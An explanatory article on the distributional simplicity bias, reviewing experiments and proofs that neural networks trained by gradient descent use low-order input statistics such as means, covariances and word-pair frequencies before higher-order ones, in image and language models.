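# Distributional simplicity bias: how neural networks learn low-order input statistics first

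## The claim and its first evidence, 2019 to 2023

The distributional simplicity bias is the tendency of a neural network, during training, to use simple statistics of its inputs, such as averages and pairwise correlations, before more complicated ones. For example, a network learning to classify photographs would first use the fact that pictures of ships tend to be blue, and only later use patterns that involve many pixels at once.

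Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) named the idea and gave the first evidence for it in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train a network, repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples, computes which small change to the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) would reduce the error on that batch, and makes that change. They conjecture that any model with adjustable parameters that learns to classify by SGD will tell its inputs apart by "increasingly higher-order input statistics as training progresses". Researchers have since reported the same progression in models that predict text and, in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026), in models that generate images.

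The conjecture is also relevant to a debate in AI safety. Some arguments about whether training would produce a model with unwanted goals rely on the premise that training favours whatever is simple, and "simple" can mean different things.

### Moments and cumulants

An input can be treated as a list of numbers, called coordinates. A photograph has one for each pixel and colour. The mean of a coordinate is its average over the data. A moment is the average of a product of coordinates, and its order is the number of factors, so a mean is a first-order moment and the average of x₁x₂ is a second-order one. The same coordinate can appear more than once, so the average of x₁⁴ is a fourth-order moment. The covariance of two coordinates measures how they vary together, and equals the average of their product minus the product of their averages.

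A moment partly repeats what lower-order moments already imply, and that subtraction removes the repeated part. What remains is called a cumulant, and covariance is the second-order cumulant.

Higher orders matter because two distributions can have the same mean and variance and still differ. A standard normal variable (the bell curve) and a fair coin flip scored +1 or −1 both have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, but the fourth moment is 3 for the normal variable and 1 for the coin. When the mean is 0, the fourth cumulant equals the fourth moment minus three times the squared variance, so it is 0 for the normal variable and −2 for the coin.

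All cumulants of a Gaussian (normal) distribution above order two are zero, so a Gaussian is the natural stand-in for data that keeps only its means and covariances. Means and covariances are called low-order statistics, and statistics of order three and above are called higher-order.

Classes in real data do differ in their higher-order statistics. In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, Batterman and Woodward (2025) turned images of handwritten digits into pure black and white and computed how often two pixels a fixed distance apart were both white, then how often three were. The three-pixel statistics were clearly better than the two-pixel ones at separating digits, such as sevens from fours.

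### Simple functions first

Networks large enough to memorise random labels nonetheless do well on examples they have never seen. One popular explanation was that SGD finds simple functions first and adds complexity only as far as the data require. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, put numbers on this. (Later work often cites the paper under the name of its third author, Kalimeris.)

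They measured how much of a network's success a simpler classifier can account for. The simpler classifier here is linear, meaning that it only adds up weighted pixel values and compares the total with a threshold. The mutual information I(F;Y) is how much the network's predictions F reveal about the true labels Y. The conditional version, I(F;Y|L), is how much they still reveal once the linear classifier's predictions L are known. The difference, I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L), is the part of the network's success that the linear classifier explains.

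One of their tasks used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and asked whether a picture belonged to the first five classes or the last five. When the network matched the linear classifier's accuracy, the explained part was 80% of the network's total. An artificial classifier exactly as informative as the linear one, but with randomly distributed errors, explained only 31%, so equal accuracy alone does not account for the 80%. As training continued, the network kept what it had in common with the linear classifier and improved on it. Small convolutional networks of two, four and six layers then explained progressively longer stretches of training, although the phases were less distinct for the deeper ones.

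Nakkiran and colleagues use "linear" to mean only that some linear classifier agrees closely with the network early in training. The network's own decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes, may still be very complex.

Others found that networks learned in order of frequency. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves and tracked how well it had learned each one. It learned the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as strong as the slowest.

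Both results describe the function that the network computes. Refinetti and colleagues instead asked which statistics of the inputs shape the network's behaviour at a given moment in training. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out that the frequency result concerns the components of the learned function while the distributional one concerns the moments of the data, and that neither is a straightforward generalisation of the other. They also suggest that networks may simply be biased towards whatever patterns are disproportionately common in their training data, and that in natural data these happen to be patterns of low order and low frequency.

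### One neuron

Refinetti and colleagues first analyzed a case simple enough to solve by hand. A single neuron takes an input x with D coordinates, forms the weighted sum λ = w·x/√D, and passes it through an S-shaped function σ. The label y is +1 or −1, and training reduces the squared error (σ(λ) − y)². Each class spreads uniformly over a rectangle in the first two coordinates, and the other coordinates are Gaussian noise. A line parallel to the first axis separates the two rectangles.

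Averaged over the data, a small training step changes the weights in proportion to

E[(y − σ(λ)) σ′(λ) x],

where E means "average" and σ′ is the slope of σ. Now write σ as a power series in λ. Since λ is itself a weighted sum of input coordinates, each further power of λ multiplies in one more factor of x, and so brings in a moment one order higher. The order of the statistics comes straight out of the order of the series.

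If the data are centred so that the overall mean is zero, keeping only the lowest term leaves E[yx], which is half the difference m between the two class means. The weights therefore grow in the direction of m, and the neuron assigns each input to the class whose mean is closer along that direction.

The next term adds E[λx], which involves the second moments of the whole data set. The weights settle where Mw is proportional to m, with M the matrix of those second moments. At first sight M looks useless for telling the classes apart, since it averages over both. But it splits into two pieces: S, the covariance inside each class (the same for both rectangles), and a quarter of mmᵀ, which comes from the gap between the means. The product mmᵀw is always some multiple of m, whatever w is, so that piece cannot change the direction. The condition reduces to Sw proportional to m, or

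w ∝ S⁻¹m.

This is Fisher's linear discriminant, a classifier that statisticians have used since the 1930s. It takes the difference between the class means and gives less weight to directions in which each class is more spread out.

For example, consider two Gaussian classes whose means differ by (2, 1), each with variance 4 in the first coordinate, variance 0.25 in the second, and no covariance between them. Along the direction (2, 1), the means are 2·2 + 1·1 = 5 apart and the variance within each class is 4·4 + 1·0.25 = 16.25, so the standard deviation is about 4.03. A boundary halfway between the means is 2.5/4.03 ≈ 0.62 standard deviations from each, which gives about 73% accuracy. Fisher's direction is (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4), or equivalently (1, 8). Along (1, 8), the means are 10 apart and the standard deviation is √20 ≈ 4.47, so the boundary is 1.12 standard deviations from each mean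 and accuracy rises to about 87%. The means differ more in the first coordinate, but that coordinate is so noisy that the neuron classifies more accurately by relying mostly on the second.

For Gaussian classes like these, the neuron stops at Fisher's direction, w₁. The rectangles are not Gaussian, so more terms of the series matter. The λ² term adds nothing, because the symmetry between the two rectangles allows its third moments to be written in terms of means and covariances. The λ³ term contains fourth moments. Refinetti and colleagues split these into the part a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance would have, which leaves the direction unchanged, and the fourth cumulant K inside the classes. Treating K as a small disturbance, they find that the weights shift from w₁ by an amount proportional to −S⁻¹K(w₁, w₁, w₁), where w₁ fills three of K's four slots.

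Its effect is easiest to see on two rectangles, each 6 wide and 1 high, whose centres differ by (3, 1), so they touch along a horizontal line without overlapping. The difference of means, (3, 1), classifies about 78% of points correctly. Fisher's direction, (1, 12), classifies about 98% correctly, misclassifying only a sliver at one corner of each rectangle. A uniform distribution on an interval has a negative fourth cumulant, and putting the values into the formula gives a correction along (1, 48). Adding some of this correction tilts the weights further towards the second coordinate, which separates the classes completely.

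When Refinetti and colleagues replaced the cumulant in the formula with the raw fourth moment, the correction pointed the wrong way.

The decision boundary is a straight line throughout training, so a measure of functional complexity based only on the boundary's shape would not change. As training proceeds, different properties of the data determine the line's angle.

The derivation cuts off an infinite series, assumes the classes are only mildly non-Gaussian, and gives the direction of the weights but not their length. Because of these limits, Refinetti and colleagues also trained the neuron numerically, one fresh example at a time. Its weights did turn first towards the difference of means and then towards Fisher's direction before reaching the perfect separator.

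They then repeated the run with two substitutes for the rectangles. One was a pair of round Gaussians with the rectangles' means, and the other was a pair of Gaussians with the rectangles' means and covariances. When tested on the real rectangles, all three neurons at first made the same errors. The neuron trained on means alone fell behind first, while the one trained on means and covariances matched the rectangle-trained neuron for longer before it too levelled off. A similar sequence appeared when the number of examples varied instead of the training time. Theorists later made this relation exact by proving how many samples are needed to learn statistics of each order in simplified models.

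### Real photographs and their clones

Refinetti and colleagues say that the algebra does not carry over even to a two-layer network. The substitution trick does carry over, and it became their main experiment. A clone is a synthetic data set that copies only chosen statistics of a real one. If a network trained on the clone does exactly as well on real images as one trained on real images, then the extra structure of the real data has made no difference to accuracy up to that point in training.

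They made three main clones of CIFAR-10. For the Gaussian mixture, they fitted one Gaussian to each of the ten classes, matching the means and covariances but not higher-order statistics. They also clipped pixel values to the valid range, which made the distribution slightly non-Gaussian. Its samples look like coloured noise to a person. For the second clone, they trained ten Wasserstein generative adversarial networks (WGANs), one per class, to generate images. Ordinary adversarial generators had produced attractive images with the wrong covariances and sometimes the wrong means, but the WGANs got both close to right. The third and most realistic clone, cifar5m, was an existing set of images from a diffusion model, labelled by a separate classifier.

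Then they trained copies of a ResNet18, a common 18-layer image network, from identical starting weights, each on either the real images or one of the clones. They tested every copy on real CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Training data | What it copies from each real class | Steps with the same accuracy as real data | Images seen by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | means and covariances only | about 50 | 6,400 |
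| WGAN | means, covariances and some higher-order structure | about 1,000 | 128,000 |
| cifar5m | the same, with more realistic images | about 2,000 | 256,000 |

The image counts are the step counts multiplied by the batch size of 128. For the first 6,400 images, about an eighth of one pass through the training set, a network trained only on coloured noise recognised real photographs as well as one trained on the photographs themselves. The result is striking, but the period is short. Even the 2,000 steps for cifar5m are only about five of the 200 passes in the schedule.

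Four other architectures showed the same order: a plain two-layer network, the small convolutional network LeNet, the much deeper DenseNet121, and a vision transformer, which has no convolutions and processes an image as a sequence of patches. This range supports the conjecture, because convolution alone could not explain the order in all of them. In the long run, the two-layer network did better on real images after training on the Gaussian mixture than after training on the WGAN images, perhaps because such a simple network gains more from exact means and covariances than from approximate shapes. Even the small LeNet did better after training on the WGAN images.

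Random initial weights do not fully explain this order of learning. They could contribute, because a sum of many pixels with random weights tends towards a Gaussian whatever the pixels look like, which might hide the higher orders at first. To test this, Refinetti and colleagues started from a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, so that its weights were large and strongly correlated. It learned faster and ended up more accurate than the same network trained from scratch, but it still went through the clones in the same order.

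Refinetti and colleagues also tested what a network learns after the Gaussian stage. It might learn higher-order cumulants, or it might describe each class with several Gaussians, such as one for cats and one for dogs within "animals". They merged the ten classes into two and compared a clone made of two Gaussians with one made of ten. LeNet's final accuracy was higher with the ten-Gaussian clone, but its accuracy diverged from the real-data curve at the same step for both, which favours the cumulant explanation.

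### How far the first evidence reaches

The clones above the Gaussian do not add one order of statistics at a time. That would require a data set with the right statistics up to order three and no higher cumulants, then one up to order four, and so on. No such distributions exist, because by an old theorem in probability, a distribution with any non-zero cumulant above order two has infinitely many. The WGAN and cifar5m clones therefore differ from the real data at many orders at once, and they are ranked by how realistic they are. The experiment is much stronger evidence that networks learn means and covariances before higher-order statistics than that they learn the third order, then the fourth, then the fifth.

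The results also hint that the network does not learn all the third-order statistics as soon as it leaves the Gaussian stage. If it did, the accuracy curves for the WGAN and cifar5m images should have split soon afterwards, because the third- and fourth-order cumulants of these two sets of images are unlikely to match each other or those of real photographs. But the curves stayed together for much longer. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that only part of each cumulant matters at that stage.

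Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because two networks can both be right 40% of the time but on different images. Refinetti and colleagues also plotted the loss, but they did not compare predictions image by image. They suggest finer measures of generalisation as a next step.

The positive results on real images come almost entirely from CIFAR-10. In an appendix, Refinetti and colleagues also tried CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 training images each, but they used only a Gaussian clone. The match held early in training for the two-layer network and LeNet, but in the deeper networks the curves separated very early. Perhaps 500 images are too few to estimate the covariances of 1,024 pixels per colour; Refinetti and colleagues leave the question to work with better clones. Batterman and Woodward, who are sympathetic to the conjecture, call the clone results "somewhat preliminary",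 and that seems fair. The experiments also give only indirect evidence about networks trained on real images, because the networks that revealed the order were trained on synthetic ones. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the experiment, training on real images and testing on synthetic ones.

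## Tests on image and language models, 2024 to 2025

Belrose and colleagues saved copies (checkpoints) of each network at many points during its training on real data and tested every copy on synthetic data. The results show more directly than the clone experiment what an ordinary network relies on at each stage of training.

If a network relies only on low-order statistics, changing those statistics should change its answers, and changing anything else should not. Belrose and colleagues turned this idea into two criteria:

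1. "Grafting" the low-order statistics of class B onto images of class A should make the network classify them as B.
2. "Deleting" the information in the higher-order statistics should not make the network less accurate.

A network has to meet both criteria. A network that used statistics of every order might also change its answer after a graft, but its accuracy would drop once the higher-order statistics were removed.

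### Edited and synthetic images

For grafting, Belrose and colleagues used optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about turning one distribution into another while moving the points as little as possible. Suppose that one pixel has an average brightness of 100 in class A, with a standard deviation of 10, and an average of 150 in class B, with a standard deviation of 20. An image from class A with a brightness of 110 is one standard deviation above its class average. The edit changes it to 170, which is one standard deviation above the average for B. For whole images the map is

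x → m_B + G(x − m_A),

where m_A and m_B are the class means and G is the matrix that turns A's covariances into B's with the least squared movement. The map also disturbs the higher-order statistics, as any stretching of the data would, but it does not in general give them B's values.

A milder edit matches each pixel's distribution separately and leaves the correlations between pixels largely intact. When Belrose and colleagues used it to edit a photograph of a Pekinese dog towards the goldfish class, the fur became reddish and the grass a little darker, but the picture was still obviously of a dog.

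For deletion, they used maximum-entropy samples, which match chosen statistics and are otherwise as random as possible. If the chosen statistics are means and covariances and the values are unbounded, the result is a Gaussian. They also made a version that stays within the valid pixel range, and simpler versions that draw each pixel independently.

The tests used two convolutional networks, ConvNeXt V2 and RegNet-Y, and a vision transformer, Swin V2, all trained on CIFAR-10. The dataset has ten classes, so random guessing would pick the grafted class 10% of the time. If the graft had no effect, a network would pick it far less often, because it would still recognise the original object. All three networks picked the grafted class well over 10% of the time, and ConvNeXt V2 picked it over 40% of the time after 1,024 training steps.

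That peak comes much later than the 50 or so steps for which Refinetti and colleagues' Gaussian clone was as good as real photographs. The step counts are not directly comparable, because the networks and training schedules differ. The clones also measure when higher-order statistics start to affect accuracy, whereas the grafts measure how much low-order statistics still influence the answer. A network can keep relying on low-order statistics long after it starts using higher-order ones.

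The deletion tests showed a similar order. Accuracy peaked earlier in training, and lower, on images with independent pixels than on images that also had the right covariances. On some data sets, some networks were temporarily more accurate on independent-pixel images than on real ones. This is probably because neighbouring pixels in a real photograph vary together, so a whole picture can be much bluer or darker than its class average. When pixels vary independently, their deviations cancel out, and every sample has nearly the typical colours of its class.

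Later in training, the networks became less sensitive to low-order statistics, and their accuracy on the edited and synthetic images often fell below chance. A network that has learned to recognise the original object should score below chance on the grafts.

The fall was small on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. Samples that match only the means and covariances of MNIST are legible as digits, so a network that learns what digits look like still classifies them correctly. Photographs of house numbers were a different kind of exception, because no network did better than chance on images that matched only their first-order statistics. Perhaps the colours, fonts and backgrounds vary so much that average pixel values are little help in identifying the digit. Networks can use low-order statistics early in training only where those statistics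 distinguish the classes.

Belrose and colleagues also built a larger data set of 200,000 images, each with four times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. The curves had the same shape, although the peaks for second-order samples were somewhat lower. Model size had very little effect across five sizes of ConvNeXt. The choice of optimiser does not explain the pattern either, since they trained RegNet-Y using SGD with momentum and the other two architectures using AdamW, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight.

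Belrose and colleagues tried to extend the test to the third order but failed. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so the table of its third-order statistics has about 29 billion entries. They adjusted 1,000 synthetic images, or about three million numbers, to match all of these entries, but the match was never close enough. Adding the partly matched third-order statistics improved accuracy in 10 of 15 combinations of model and data set, but they place little weight on this. Their image results, like those of the clone experiment, do not separate the third order from the fourth.

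### Word frequencies as moments

Belrose and colleagues proved that text has means and covariances, even though it consists of tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than numbers, and that these are its n-gram frequencies. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, so unigram frequencies count single tokens and bigram frequencies count adjacent pairs.

If a text has two tokens, each either "hot" or "dog", one-hot encoding represents it with four numbers. The first number is 1 if the first token is "hot" and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the first token is "dog" and 0 otherwise. The third and fourth numbers encode the second token in the same way.

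| Text | (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| hot dog | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 40% |
| hot hot | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 10% |
| dog hot | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 20% |
| dog dog | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 30% |

The mean of x₁ is 0.5, which is how often "hot" comes first. The product x₁x₄ is 1 only for "hot dog", so its mean is the frequency of that bigram, 0.4. This mean is a second-order moment. The covariance is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.05, which is positive because "hot dog" is slightly more common than it would be if the two words were independent. Repeating a coordinate doesn't change a product, since x₁² = x₁ when x₁ is 0 or 1. A moment of order n is therefore the frequency of some pattern of at most n tokens.

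Language models convert one-hot vectors into shorter lists of numbers called embeddings. The conversion is linear, so two sets of texts with the same n-gram frequencies up to order k also have the same embedding moments up to order k.

The theorem includes patterns with gaps, such as "hot" and then "dog" with any one word between them. Belrose and colleagues left these out of their experiments because including them would take too much memory. Matching ordinary bigrams therefore matches a text's second-order statistics only for adjacent tokens.

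### The rise and fall in Pythia

Belrose and colleagues tested Pythia, a suite of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training, at sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They generated two kinds of nonsense text using token statistics from Pythia's training data. In the unigram text, each token appears with its usual frequency but independently of the others. In the bigram text, each token depends only on the one before it. They then measured the models' loss on both kinds of text. Loss is lower when a model gives the actual next token a higher probability.

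For every model size, loss on both kinds of text reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, then rose until about step 1,000. The low point came earlier for unigrams than for bigrams. Both low points fell within the first 0.2% of a run of 143,000 steps, although each step covers about two million tokens. Changing the random seed made very little difference, and a longer learning-rate warm-up did not consistently change the curves.

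Up to this point the curves resemble those of the image networks. But after 2¹⁰ steps the loss fell again, which Belrose and colleagues attribute to in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict what follows. A model with this ability can infer the token frequencies of a nonsense text from the part it has already processed. In the 12-billion-parameter model, loss was equally high at all positions at early checkpoints, but at later ones it declined from the start of a text to its end. This change appeared at about the step where the loss began its second fall. Belrose and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is a coincidence in timing, but the explanation fits well.

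In the smaller models, the loss rose again late in training. Belrose and colleagues speculate that more sophisticated features displace the early n-gram knowledge in small models, while large ones have room for both. However, the loss on nonsense text can rise even if a model has lost nothing, because a model that has learned to expect grammatical sentences will predict random word pairs worse even if it still stores the pair frequencies.

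### Interactions among many tokens

Longer patterns are hard to count because a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens already allows a trillion possible triples. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, avoided counting by building models that cannot represent interactions above a chosen order and generating clones from them.

Transformers, the design behind most language models, use attention to combine information from different positions in a text. The weights in this combination normally depend on the words, but in the simplified attention that Rende and colleagues used, they depend only on the positions. The model fills in a hidden token. A single layer adds up one contribution from each visible token, so it can capture how the hidden token depends on each visible token separately, but not how it depends on two of them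 jointly.

The model squares each value between layers. Squaring a sum creates products, as in (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b², so a two-layer model's prediction of the hidden token can depend on two visible tokens together, which is an interaction among three tokens. Each further layer doubles the number of visible tokens that can appear in one product, so n layers capture interactions among at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 tokens. Rende and colleagues used two, four and six layers, which gives limits of 3, 9 and 33 tokens.

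These limits apply to interactions, not directly to moments, but the two are closely related. For example, the maximum-entropy distribution with given frequencies for every pair of tokens contains only pairwise interactions.

They trained the simplified models on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. To make the clones, they started from 620 real examples, then repeatedly hid tokens and let the model propose replacements. The three-token clone resembles a story but is incoherent, with sentences such as "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

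Finally, they trained standard transformers on the real stories and tested them on the clones. The first was a four-layer BERT-style model, which fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Its loss on the three-token clone barely changed after 10,000 steps. Its loss on the nine-token clone fell until about 30,000 steps and then levelled off. Its loss on the 33-token clone, and on one generated by a BERT-style model with no such limit, was still falling at 100,000 steps. A similar experiment on Wikipedia text gave the same order. A two-layer GPT-style model, which predicts the next token from the preceding ones, stopped improving on the low-order clones within 500 steps but kept improving on the others.

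In a controlled test, Rende and colleagues also trained a simplified three-layer model on artificial sequences in which tokens interact in groups of four. The model's loss first levelled off at that of the best two-token approximation, then at that of the best three-token approximation, before the model learned the full structure. This is the clearest example of a network learning the orders one at a time, although the model was small and the data were designed for the purpose.

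The main weakness, which they acknowledge, is the sampling. Every cloned text starts as a real one, so some higher-order correlations may survive the replacements. Clones made with 20 and 70 rounds of replacement gave very similar loss curves, which makes a large effect less likely but does not rule one out.

### Other architectures and larger models

Before these tests, *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (Chang and Bergen, 2021) had already found that several language models, including an older recurrent type called the LSTM, first matched unigram frequencies too closely and then bigram frequencies. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) gives a finer timeline for a small transformer. The model came close to the bigram frequencies by about step 900 and learned common three- and four-token sequences between then and step 6,500.

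In the broadest study, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined 1,418 checkpoints from Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, replications of GPT-2, and 18 models they trained themselves. Six of the 18 used Mamba and six used RWKV, two designs that process text sequentially without standard attention.

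Michaelov and colleagues tested the models on real sentences, leaving out any that appeared in the training data. For each word, they compared the model's probability with the probability implied by n-gram counts, for n from 1 to 5. In every type of model, the correlation between the two peaked first for unigrams during training, then for bigrams, and so on. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models. This supports the view that Pythia had not gone back to predicting ordinary text from word pairs when its loss on nonsense text fell a second time.

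At the unigram peak, a formula based on word frequency, 5-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the context explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. At the end of training, it still explained at least half. The models came to rely less on word frequency, but they continued to give common words more probability than the 5-gram counts would justify.

The phases were so similar across designs that Michaelov and colleagues suggest the task of predicting the next word may be the main cause. However, their Mamba and RWKV models had only 130 to 169 million parameters and were trained on only about two billion tokens. The evidence for larger models comes from transformers. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports that in Pythia models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, agreement with n-gram statistics peaked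 partway through training and then levelled off or fell slightly.

The largest models in these n-gram tests have 12 billion parameters, but a looser test used models with up to 32 billion. For that test, in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo-2 models, whose training data is public, questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. At each checkpoint, they checked what best predicted the model's choice: how often each name had appeared in training, which name came first in the question, or the true sizes.

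At the first public checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, after nine billion tokens, name frequency was the best predictor of the model's answers in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine versions where the correct answer is the smaller item. The more common name is usually wrong in those versions, so the result does not simply reflect early knowledge of the answers. Position usually became the best predictor next, and the true values last, if at all. On the question of country size, the true values never replaced position as the best predictor for the models with one and seven billion parameters.

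Chan and colleagues also tested whether the data caused the early frequency phase. They trained models of 163 million parameters on text selected so that all the names were about equally common, and the phase became much weaker. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, controlled changes to training data would give the strongest evidence about such effects, but researchers rarely make them at realistic scale because of the cost.

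The frequency of a name is a first-order statistic, so the opening phase fits the distributional simplicity bias. The later phases are less informative, because a preference for the first or last name does not obviously correspond to a statistic of any particular order.

### Erased or built upon

A language model that no longer predicts from word pairs alone may have lost the word-pair statistics, or may still use them as a component. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched trained models of up to one billion parameters for a small set of parameters that would reproduce bigram (word-pair) predictions when all the others, apart from the embeddings and some normalisation settings, were zero.

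They found such sets in every model. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia, 0.17% of the non-embedding parameters gave predictions that correlated at 0.96 with the bigram statistics, compared with 0.63 for the full model. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia, the set they analysed was a larger share, at 8.5%.

Finding these sets is weak evidence on its own, because the search selects for bigram predictions and partly succeeded even in networks with random weights. Removing the parameters is a better test. When Chang and Bergen removed the bigram parameters from a trained model, its predictions became far worse, and it generated text that repeated one frequent token. Removing a random set of the same size, spread over the layers in the same way, had almost no effect.

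They also traced the sets through training. In the one-billion-parameter model, bigram knowledge was easiest to extract at around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions had most resembled bigrams. The model's internal bigram knowledge was therefore still improving while its predictions were becoming less like bigrams. The correlation with bigram statistics for 500,000 parameters then fell slightly, from 0.95 at step 4,000 to 0.92 at the end of training. Chang and Bergen suggest that training may have partly adapted these parameters for more nuanced predictions.

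These results are evidence against erasure, at least for bigrams. They are consistent with the idea that later learning builds on the early statistics, but they do not prove it, because removing the parameters would also do damage if they had since gained other functions.

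## Why the order arises and what changes it, 2023 to 2026

The one-neuron calculation derives the order in a single solvable case. For networks in general, Belrose and colleagues give a looser argument, which expands the loss around the average input μ. With a single input coordinate x, the average loss is

E[L(x)] = L(μ) + (1/2) L″(μ) E[(x − μ)²] + (1/6) L‴(μ) E[(x − μ)³] + …,

where L″ and L‴ are the second and third derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. There is no first-derivative term because x − μ averages to zero. Each later term is a moment of the data, measured from the mean, times a derivative that depends on the network. With many coordinates, the series also includes mixed products such as (x₁ − μ₁)(x₂ − μ₂).

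If every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, higher-order moments tend to be smaller, because multiplying by another number below 1 shrinks a product, but there are also more of them. Belrose and colleagues expect these two effects roughly to cancel. The coefficients still fall quickly, from 1/2 at order two to 1/24 at order four and 1/720 at order six. The early terms therefore dominate if the derivatives of an untrained network are not too large, and gradient descent can reduce the loss most through them. As training adapts the derivatives to the data, the later terms grow, and Belrose and colleagues find it "natural to suppose" that they grow roughly in order.

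This motivates the conjecture but does not prove it. The cancellation assumes independent coordinates, but neighbouring pixels vary together. ReLU, a common activation function, has no such series, although smooth functions can approximate it closely. Most importantly, the series describes the loss at one moment in training, and a term that starts small could still grow fast. Expanding in the weights instead of the inputs does not prove the conjecture either. Any smooth model is nearly linear in its weights at first and then nearly quadratic, but Refinetti and colleagues point out that this approximation fails early in training for networks that learn their own features.

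### How many examples each order takes

Proofs based on the number of training examples exist for simpler models. Bardone and Goldt (2024) designed a data set in *Sliding Down the Stairs* called the mixed cumulant model, in which statistics of different orders carry separate signals. The task is to distinguish pure Gaussian noise with d coordinates from inputs that differ from noise along two hidden directions, u and v.

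Along u, the structured inputs are still Gaussian but more spread out, so their covariance reveals u. Along v, each input is shifted one way or the other with equal probability, and rescaling then returns the variance to exactly 1. At the signal strength in their simulations, the values along v cluster around +0.95 and −0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.30 around each. The mean is 0 and the variance is 0.95² + 0.30² ≈ 1, as for noise. The third moment is also 0, so the fourth cumulant is the lowest-order statistic that reveals v.

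For the proofs, Bardone and Goldt used a single neuron whose weights form a vector of length 1. They trained it by online SGD, which takes a new example at every step, so the number of steps equals the number of examples. They measured progress by the overlap α between the weights and a hidden direction. The overlap is 1 when the two align perfectly and about 1/√d at a random start, which is 0.1 for d = 100.

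When the overlap α is small, the loss is approximately a constant minus cαᵏ. The power k is the information exponent, which Bardone and Goldt take from earlier work by Ben Arous and colleagues. It is 2 for the covariance direction u and 4 for the cumulant direction v. The slope of the loss, which drives the weight updates, is proportional to αᵏ⁻¹. At an overlap of 0.1, αᵏ⁻¹ is 0.1 for u but only 0.001 for v.

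When k is 3 or more, online SGD needs on the order of dᵏ⁻¹ examples, up to logarithms. A rough calculation gives d³ for k = 4. An overlap α that starts at 1/√d and grows at a rate α³ needs a time proportional to d to become large. The learning rate must be tiny, or noise from individual examples would exceed the weak signal, so each unit of time takes about d² steps and the total is about d³ examples. When k = 2, the overlap grows exponentially, and the total is only about d examples.

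With d = 100, the neuron therefore needs about 100 examples to find u and about a million to find v, ignoring constants and logarithms. Bardone and Goldt also prove that with far fewer than d³ examples and a small enough learning rate, the neuron learns nothing about v, so in this model it provably learns u before v.

The difficulty comes from limited computation, not from a lack of information in the data. Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*, studied how many examples are needed to detect any difference between the two classes when the task has only the cumulant direction. About d examples are enough with unlimited computing time, but efficient algorithms need about d² if a widely used but unproved conjecture holds.

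| Signal | Learner | Examples needed | For d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | one neuron, online SGD | d | 100 |
| Fourth cumulant | unlimited computing time | d | 100 |
| Fourth cumulant | efficient algorithms | d² | 10,000 |
| Fourth cumulant | one neuron, online SGD | d³ | 1,000,000 |

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. Its middle two rows are for detecting a difference between the classes, which may be easier than finding v. In simulations, two-layer networks succeeded with about d² examples. Models that train only an output layer on fixed random features did no better than guessing with the same amount of data, so learning from the fourth cumulant with so few examples seems to require a network that can change its features.

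### Why real networks are faster

For CIFAR-10 photographs, d³ is about 29 billion, yet Refinetti and colleagues' ResNet18 began to benefit from higher-order statistics after about 6,400 images. Bardone and Goldt noticed the same mismatch in two-layer networks, which stopped improving for long periods between one order and the next when trained on the mixed cumulant model but improved smoothly on CIFAR-10.

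Bardone and Goldt trace the difference to an unrealistic assumption. In the basic model, an input's random shift along u is independent of its coin flip along v. When they linked the two hidden variables so that the coin always matched the sign of the shift, the plateaus disappeared, and a two-layer network with 128 input coordinates began to use the higher-order signal after about 10,000 steps instead of more than a million. For the single neuron, they prove that any fixed positive correlation reduces the number of examples needed to find v from about d³ to about d, again up to logarithms.

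The correlation adds a term to the loss that is proportional to the product of the two overlaps. The push towards v is then proportional to the overlap with u, which is already growing quickly, and no longer depends on the cube of a tiny number. However, if the two overlaps start with opposite signs, the same term pushes both towards zero, so the guarantee covers only half of all random starts. The wide two-layer networks did not have this problem, probably because some of their neurons always start with matching signs.

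Because the correlation also makes v visible in the covariance, Bardone and Goldt checked whether the network was still learning only second-order statistics. They tested it on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance as the structured inputs. After about 10,000 steps its error on the two kinds of data diverged, so by then it was also using higher-order statistics, which the covariance had helped it find sooner. This is a proven mechanism by which later learning can build on earlier learning, a possibility that the bigram experiments left open.

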